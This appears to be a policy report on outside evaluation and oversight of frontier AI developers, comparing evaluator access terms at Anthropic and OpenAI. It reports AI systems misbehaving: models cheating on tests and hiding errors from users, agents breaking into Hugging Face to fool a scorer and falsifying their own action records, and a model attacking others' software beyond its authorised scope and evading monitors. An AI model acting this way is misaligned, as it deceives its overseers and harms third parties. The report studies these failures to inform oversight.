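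If the executive branch sets the rules, it can keep them from the public. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the federal framework for reviewing models, which followed a voluntary scheme ordered in June, was not public in August, and that smaller AI labs objected. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) asked the administration to release the framework, arguing that Congress needed to see it in order to legislate. Every company can at least read a statute, and outsiders can hold both the company and the government to it.

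### Developers who ask for rules

Leading developers often say they want regulation. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that a government agency should license the most powerful models and that independent auditors should check them. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that Congress should set the rules instead. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which doesn't require outside testing, and Amodei has since called on governments to require embedded evaluators at all frontier developers.

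A company can, without hypocrisy, want one national rule instead of fifty state rules and support compulsory testing while opposing a government veto. Unlike a veto, testing leaves the final decision to the company. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal is harder to reconcile with his later view, though he may have changed his mind.

Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also compared AI safety to road safety when arguing for spreading AI widely, saying that better roads, seat belts and traffic laws made cars safer without stopping people from driving. The comparison, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), supports legislation at least as well, since carmakers have to fit seat belts whether or not they think a particular model needs them.

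A company risks little by supporting regulation in general terms while no bill is close to passing. A developer that wants mandatory testing could show it by publishing a clause it would accept, specifying which decisions the test must precede, who picks the evaluator, how long the evaluator gets and what the company would pay for skipping the test. If the developer then opposed a particular bill, legislators could see whether it objected to the drafting or to mandatory testing itself.

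## Whether voluntary promises of outside input are kept

Developers have a mixed record since 2023 of keeping their promises to bring in outsiders. Outsiders can't fully check the oldest promises, and in the most closely watched recent case, two rivals made nearly the same pledge on the same day and have carried it out very differently. The record matters because there would be less need for a law requiring outside input if developers reliably kept their promises, and it would hardly matter whether a promise said "may" or "will" if they routinely broke them.

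### How companies scored on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies that had accepted the 2023 commitments. Seven joined in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 smaller ones, each taken word for word from the original. For each of the 30, they gave a company one point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the wording required, and zero if they did not.

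The researchers read blog posts, technical reports and policies that the companies published by the end of 2024, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They left out press reports and leaks. This kept the comparison fairly even-handed, since each company could raise its score by publishing more.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

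A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a promise, so the scores don't show that the companies broke nearly half of their promises. The companies had promised to publish what they did under only one of the eight commitments. The lowest average, 17%, was for protecting model weights, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences where thieves can read about them. A point doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did, because the company might have done the same without it.

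The scores are even less informative about outside input. External red-teaming is one of the 30 items, so a company could score 97% without ever hiring an outside red team. A yes-or-no answer also leaves out how long the testers had, which version of the model they tested and whether anyone acted on the results. The commitment on "third-party reporting" is about bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding and reporting flaws. Bounties can improve a product, but they don't require the company to consult anyone before it makes a decision.

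The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company slightly behind the leader could release its best model yet without outside testing and still keep its promise. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one.

Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the design of the commitments. The White House set up no way to monitor what the companies did or to tell the public about it, and much of the wording was too vague to show what would count as keeping a commitment. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been kept. They also suggest that each company publish a report, for instance after six months, on what it did under each commitment and whether it would have done the same anyway. Their criticism of the design is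 more persuasive than the percentages because it doesn't depend on how anyone scored a particular document.

Government testers have also worked with developers under voluntary agreements, and some concrete results are public. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the US government's testing body, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI's staff had early access, which helped them understand how the system was built. They later attacked the released version and found two flaws that could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computers the agent was using. This cooperation was useful, but the attack that OpenAI describes came after the release, so it could not have informed the decision to release the product.

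### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators with "employee-like access to verify safety practices and report incidents", as quoted in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day.

These pledges are a better test of voluntary promises than the 2023 commitments because two close rivals promised roughly the same thing at the same time, so their later actions can be compared. Evaluators were also likely to tell the public what access they had received, so nobody would have to work it out from hundreds of company documents.

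The phrase "employee-like access" was still loose, because an engineer who trains models can open far more files than a recruiter can. Amodei had tied it to the permissions of the company's internal risk teams. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations tried to pin the idea down further in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked all frontier developers to embed evaluators on at least these terms:

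- Evaluators keep full editorial control. No developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes payment depend on what they find.
- Each developer brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.
- Evaluators can disclose their methods, their findings and the terms they work under, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The developer has a limited time to request redactions, and can do so only to protect a few critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
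- Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding, if their conclusions are unflattering.
- Evaluators get the same access as the developer's own highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties. This includes candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Others with a more direct interest in the answer included Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, a nonprofit that later agreed to assess OpenAI, and Charles Foster, who works on policy at METR. All of them signed in a personal capacity.

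These conditions set demanding requirements for access but don't require developers to involve evaluators in decisions. A developer could meet all five and still release a model without asking its evaluators what they thought. A duty to consult would need a sixth condition, such as requiring the developer to hear from the evaluators before it trains, releases or internally uses a model above some threshold.

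The condition on variety addresses a concern that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had raised. He welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

On the day the letter came out, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said this would include red-teaming models, assessing their alignment (whether they behave as their developer intends) and testing their safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation.

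The choice of Accenture fits badly with the letter's condition on other business. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out this relationship. A consultancy that earns money by helping clients use Claude could lose income if its own evaluators published something alarming about Claude. Anthropic is also paying Accenture directly for the evaluation work, though it wants pooled or government funding in the long term.

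In Anthropic's defence, it may have settled the deal with Accenture before it saw the letter. Accenture also knows how businesses use AI, which a small research nonprofit may not. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that the arrangement was not exclusive and that Anthropic would name other evaluators in the following weeks. If Anthropic had appointed only Accenture, it would have kept Amodei's promise mostly in form rather than in substance.

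On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can require only limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of how its models are built.

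Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds details that make the arrangement more convincing. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. METR can say publicly if it thinks a redaction goes too far, but it can't reveal what Anthropic removed. The team also keeps its work separate from the rest of METR, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

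Anthropic withholds some information about model architecture from METR because METR's evaluators may also work for Anthropic's competitors. The worry is sensible, and Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason, but Anthropic decides whether the reason is strong enough. Its other partners, including Accenture and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, are covered by a separate three-level access system, so METR's terms don't necessarily apply to them.

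These terms are better than those METR had shortly before. When METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text, as Tom's Guide noted. METR has since publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its November review of the company's risk report.

Anthropic therefore seems to have kept the central part of Amodei's promise within 33 days. The main reservation is that much of what the public knows about the terms comes from Anthropic's own announcement. Critics have also questioned METR's independence from Anthropic's investors and staff, although METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Because Amodei made the pledge outside the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could let the arrangement lapse without changing that policy.

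### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI took about twice as long. In October, after dismissing three employees who had worked on safety, the company said it was "actively finalizing contracts with third-party safety assessors", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

Apollo Research will look for subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had found that one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, began during training to leave instructions for its future versions, advising them to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that tough tests do not bring it out, that models have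 not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

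Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the best account of any of these agreements, listing its terms one by one. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describes many of Apollo's terms. The table compares both agreements with the September pledge and METR's position at Anthropic.

| | Amodei's pledge, which Altman promised to match | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
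|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Outsiders with desks, badges and company laptops | Six people, from October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI must approve each person |
| Systems and data | Permissions mostly comparable to those of internal risk teams | Tools broadly comparable to those of internal risk teams | Relevant code, training data, logs and intermediate versions of models, within agreed questions, models and periods | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
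| Conversations with employees | Direct | Employees encouraged to treat METR staff as colleagues | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction and publication | No editorial control by the company | No prior approval; redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance | Apollo writes its own conclusions; OpenAI can limit the evidence it publishes | Transluce writes its own report; OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
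| Role in decisions | Evaluators can follow decisions on building and deploying models | None reported | None reported | None, but Transluce can take concerns to a committee of the board |

The last row matters most to anyone who wants a duty to consult. Neither company has said it will wait for an evaluator's findings before it trains, releases or internally uses a model. The closest thing is Transluce's planned 2027 study of how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for public release. Outsiders could learn a good deal from it about how the company makes these decisions, but it would not give Transluce a say in them.

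OpenAI's terms differ most from the pledge in limiting which employees may talk to Apollo. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who thinks managers are ignoring a problem therefore couldn't discuss it with Apollo without OpenAI knowing. Some people would still raise the problem, but the most worried employees may also be the most afraid of losing their jobs.

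Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also complained that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not yet on the list, and that it has a process for confirming things they learn informally. That process is useful only if OpenAI is willing to confirm awkward facts, though Apollo's agreement at least allows it to report a refusal.

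Transluce faces a different restriction that seems just as serious. It will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only on models that OpenAI has already released. Yet OpenAI says these first assessments focus on training and internal use, where outsiders can learn least by themselves. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can press the company about it.

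Other parts of Transluce's agreement are good. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Readers of the final report should therefore be able to see where the investigation had to stop.

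METR's access at OpenAI is narrower than it wanted, and much narrower than its access at Anthropic. In October, METR wrote that independent experiments on unreleased models would ideally involve access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to the magazine Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. METR can set its own priorities and choose which experiments to try, within the training run OpenAI selected and the access they agreed on. The scope of METR's second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, was still under discussion.

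Goodfire's work is harder to count as outside assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the "primary audience" will be its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an organisation that helps repair a training run is in an awkward position if later asked to judge whether the run was safe.

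### A first phase or a retreat

OpenAI presents these agreements as a beginning. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila said that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Some evidence supports this. When three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack in the summer, they had a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, whereas Apollo's team will have four months. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, based on broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

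A short trial can be a reasonable way to start. OpenAI may want to learn whether it can trust outsiders with its training data before it gives them more, and assessors may not know what to request until they have seen what exists. OpenAI also chose four organisations with different skills, as the open letter recommended.

Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed employees, takes the opposite view. He wrote that Altman's September promise now looked like "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". His dismissal gives him a reason to think badly of OpenAI, but he had been its technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knows better than most people what evaluators need from the company.

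OpenAI's wording gives his view some support. Its announcement linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord and, as thezvi points out, did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI has arguably done more than the accord requires, but it was measuring its agreements against the easier of its two promises.

The lack of standards is real but explains little. Anthropic wrote in September that there were no standards for evaluators' access or reporting, but gave METR broad access a month later. By November, OpenAI could have started from Anthropic's terms or from the conditions in the open letter. A company also doesn't need an industry standard to let its employees speak freely to an assessor it has chosen and vetted.

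Security would be a better reason for caution. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold information from Apollo for security or technical reasons, or to protect intellectual property. Some of this withholding is surely justified. But Anthropic, which has similar secrets to protect, has mainly defined what METR can't see, whereas OpenAI has mostly defined what its assessors are allowed to see.

This difference affects what evaluators are likely to find. An evaluator with a list of exclusions can follow an unexpected lead unless it reaches something on the list, but one with a list of permissions has to know what to ask for and get the company to agree. For example, TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, said outsiders need the training data to tell whether a developer trained its model to do well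 on a test of whether it resists being shut down. An evaluator allowed to examine only the finished model could easily mistake the result of such training for good behaviour.

Altman has therefore not kept his promise so far. The clearest evidence is Transluce's statement that its own access is "not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access, since Transluce has little reason to understate what it was given. The first round of agreements will look like a cautious start if, in 2027, OpenAI lets assessors contact employees without its permission and publish findings about internal models. It will look like a retreat, and Korbak will have been right, if OpenAI renews the same terms.

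People could reach this judgement within days of OpenAI's announcement because Altman had named a standard and the assessors had published their terms. Nobody could have judged the 2023 commitments as quickly. This suggests that precise wording is useful even when a company might not keep its promise, because outsiders can then see the shortfall while there is still time to change the terms.

But publicity did not secure employee-like access at OpenAI. Altman had made his promise publicly, and a direct competitor had already acted on a similar one, yet OpenAI still signed narrower agreements. Its critics can't force it to do more. A legal requirement would have changed little at Anthropic, which gave METR broad access in about a month without one. It would matter much more at a company that makes the same promise and then gives less access than it promised.

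## What outside reviewers have found and what limits them

Employee-like access is worth having only if outsiders find things the developer has missed and the developer then acts differently. Three reviews of OpenAI's models between June and September 2026 offer some evidence on both points. In each, outsiders learned something the public would probably not have known otherwise, but nobody has shown that any of the reviews delayed or changed a release.

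### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released publicly by August. METR had remote access to the finished model and a version without guardrails, but didn't hold a copy of either. It could also read the model's raw reasoning, and it received OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR wanted to measure Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same way.

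| How METR counts a detected cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discards the attempt) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given; far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and was below the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it, so the outside review depended partly on the company's own evidence.

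The discovery about cheating was still useful, because anyone who saw only the 11-hour figure would have thought the measurement much more reliable than it was. In its summary, METR does not mention how many days it had or any change OpenAI made in response.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, when they were supposed to be taking a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test and meant each to work alone. The test's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed that they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used.

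Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They expected the scorer to check how each agent had reached its answer, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. In about 7% of the transcripts, the investigators also found agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only in small trials.

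Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI invited them for two days at the end of July, then twice more in August to address questions and gaps they had noted in the data, for six days in all. They started with about 285 transcripts and ended with about 1,300. They also had 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the unreleased model behind roughly 95% of the agents or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

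The extra days let Wijk and colleagues correct a mistake they would probably have missed in a two-day review. They had at first thought that names recurring on the board referred to phases of a joint project. On their third visit, they learned that these were the names of agents, usually ones that had given other agents hundreds of assignments.

It is harder to say what the investigators found that OpenAI had missed, because OpenAI's staff were still investigating and learning at the same time. In one clear but modest example, OpenAI told the investigators that it could not feasibly work out when each agent had taken each action with the time and computing power available. During their second visit, the investigators built a method to estimate those times. OpenAI also drew on their work in its own report.

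The public probably gained more from the investigation than OpenAI did. Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for it, wrote that the outsiders had "revealed the scale of this incident", according to Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

The investigators arrived more than two weeks after the attack, so they could influence only later decisions. The most important was the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eight days after the investigators published their findings. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI put strict controls on training and testing after the incident, tightened them when it determined that Astra might reach Critical cyber capability, and paused any work that didn't comply. OpenAI attributes these substantial changes to the incident and its own assessment of Astra, not to the outside report.

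The outside reviewers were in no position to recommend such changes. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which did not cover the quality of its safeguards, its planned repairs, whether the incident fitted a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training or how far the break-in had gone. Anyone deciding whether to continue training a similar model would want to know about these omitted topics. METR acknowledges that a full investigation of causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

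The attack also makes part of METR's June evaluation look too optimistic. OpenAI had told METR about some internal incidents, including the model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these, because a company that notices such things would probably also notice worse. But OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. METR could judge OpenAI's monitoring only by the incidents that OpenAI had noticed and passed on. METR had warned in June that a test before release cannot show whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitors, because finding that out requires deep access to internal systems.

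### UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its release, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the institute measured how often the model tampered with other people's software outside the scope of its task. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Help Net Security does not report how long the institute had to run the tests.

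The test may have invited the behaviour, since Astra often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. But Astra still occasionally completed an attack when UK AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. The institute's main worry about its result was that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The institute thought it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation, but did not claim to have shown this.

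On launch day, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the figures behind a related claim. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, or about 6 and 13 per 10,000 tasks. UK AISI found the opposite ranking, with Astra more than four times as likely as Sol to carry out a forbidden attack.

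Both results can be right, because a model may behave better than its predecessor in everyday programming and worse when someone gives it a hacking task and removes the filters. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's summary would have concluded that Astra respected limits better in general. Of the three reviews, this one gives the best evidence that outsiders can find a problem that a developer's main measurements don't show.

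The effect on the release is much less clear. Socket was discussing the evaluation in early September, but UK AISI didn't publish its own account until 28 September, 25 days after the release. OpenAI launched Astra with its filters on and with extra monitoring for misbehaviour. Both are sensible responses to such a finding, but OpenAI has not said whether the finding prompted either. On 9 September it revised the system card to explain that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting, but it did not attribute that change to an outside finding either.

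OpenAI says its own investigation found that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. That finding affected how the company handled the model more than any other. Insiders can therefore reach alarming conclusions about their own model and act on them. Outside reviewers may matter more when a developer's own measurements give a result it likes.

### Whether a finding has ever changed a release

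Apart from the US government's dealings with Anthropic over Fable 5, no public record shows that an outside reviewer's finding delayed or blocked the release of a frontier model. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, and Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, attributed the decision to OpenAI's internal tests. This case looks most like an exception because Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* mentions the decision directly after UK AISI's result and links it to the worry that safeguards may not contain such behaviour in future models.

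There is no public example of outside findings delaying a release, but it could have happened without becoming public. Evaluators sign confidentiality agreements, and a company that postponed a launch after a bad report could present the delay as its own caution. But developers like to advertise that they listen to outsiders, so if outside findings often delayed releases, some company would probably have said so by now.

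Developers have fixed flaws that outside reviewers found. In 2025, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that at first seemed useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and OpenAI reports that the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

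UK AISI's work on biological misuse in the same year is the closest example of outside testing changing a release. Its staff tested the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and the then-unreleased GPT-5, met OpenAI's staff weekly, and sent them more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded with engineering changes, stricter policy enforcement and, in some cases, retraining. Some of these changes were probably made to GPT-5 before its release, but the account comes from OpenAI and does not link particular fixes to the launch.

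Most of these were specific faults that OpenAI could fix without delaying a launch. A tendency to exceed instructions, like the one UK AISI found in Astra, can't be fixed in a day, and acting on it fully might mean weeks of further training or a narrower release. The record is therefore consistent with OpenAI acting on outsiders' findings when doing so is easy, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a finding called for a long delay.

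Reviewers' findings can also influence people other than the developer. On 1 December, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated company network in every run they completed. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their defences.

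The test had real weaknesses. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching the network, and an error in its set-up gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. Even so, a hospital or bank can use such a warning whether or not OpenAI changes anything.

### Who approves the text

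An evaluator can influence the public only through what it is allowed to publish. METR tested Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check for confidential information without judging its conclusions, and it says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

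The Hugging Face investigators had somewhat better terms. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but the investigators could describe the scope of their work and state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They said it had not, apart from the cases they marked in the text. OpenAI limited them to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in their private report, so they had to paraphrase the rest. OpenAI also commented on matters other than confidentiality, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

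Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and they write that this affected "judgment calls" in drafting and in negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no sign that they hid anything important. But even a contract that gave reviewers unrestricted publication rights would not remove this pressure, because the developer could still decline to invite them again.

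This is a strong argument for making outside input compulsory. If a company must admit an evaluator after every serious incident, the evaluator has less reason to be tactful. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, with the law requiring it if companies don't offer it.

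### Short visits and unreliable readers

Time is often the main limit. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days of access to Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. Under AEF-1, the voluntary standard that Transluce also uses, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the time it had. NPR quotes Dave Kasten of Palisade Research as saying that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release, and that he expected this to get worse.

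Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator who turns down four days of access may get no access at all. He thinks this would change only if the law required evaluations and specified how extensive they must be.

More time would help reviewers less if there were too much evidence for them to read. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do much of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also hard to check. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

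The choice of model to read the transcripts made this worse. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents they were investigating. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so their account may be too charitable. They saw no case of it lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Using another developer's model would have avoided this conflict of interest, but OpenAI might have had to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor.

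These problems probably affect the account of the agents' motives more than the account of who took part. The investigators tested the completeness of their data by tracing 100 randomly chosen messages back to transcripts, and estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They could not have done anything similar in six days without AI help.

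Reading a model's reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers instructed it to try. Transcripts alone may therefore not be enough for either outsiders or insiders, so this difficulty is no reason to prefer insiders.

Outside testing can also do harm. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in one of the British institute's cyber tests took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made since the incident and the work that remained. The incident supports developers who worry about giving outsiders a powerful model with its filters off, though OpenAI and Anthropic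 have had similar accidents in their own tests.

### Few evaluators, and who pays them

METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff, worked on both the Sol test and the Hugging Face investigation, and has since agreed to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC (2026) that the field is "not robust enough right now". If the law required a careful outside review of every major model next month, there would probably be too few people to do it.

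Funding for outside evaluators is growing quickly. In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced a $40 million funding round. But commitments still have to be paid, and even with the money in hand, evaluators need time to hire experienced staff. Many of the people with the right skills work at the companies they would have to assess.

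METR depends on developers mainly for free computing and access to models, rather than for fees. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 over six days. That is nearly 3% of the contributions METR received in 2024. METR has acknowledged in a report that free computing and work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

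A pooled fund could help evaluators that depend on fees. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed that each leading company contribute perhaps 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI, which they put at roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so that no company could reward a lenient one. They would also limit how long an assessor could work with the same company. They note that evaluators can have other ties to AI companies, such as shares from a past job or hopes of a future one.

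Such a fund would address reviewers' funding but not their access, because OpenAI could still decide whether METR sees the next model. California took a small step towards public oversight of the profession in September, when Governor Newsom signed two bills on verification organisations and AI auditors that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's leadership, and they and OpenAI have since given incompatible accounts of what happened.

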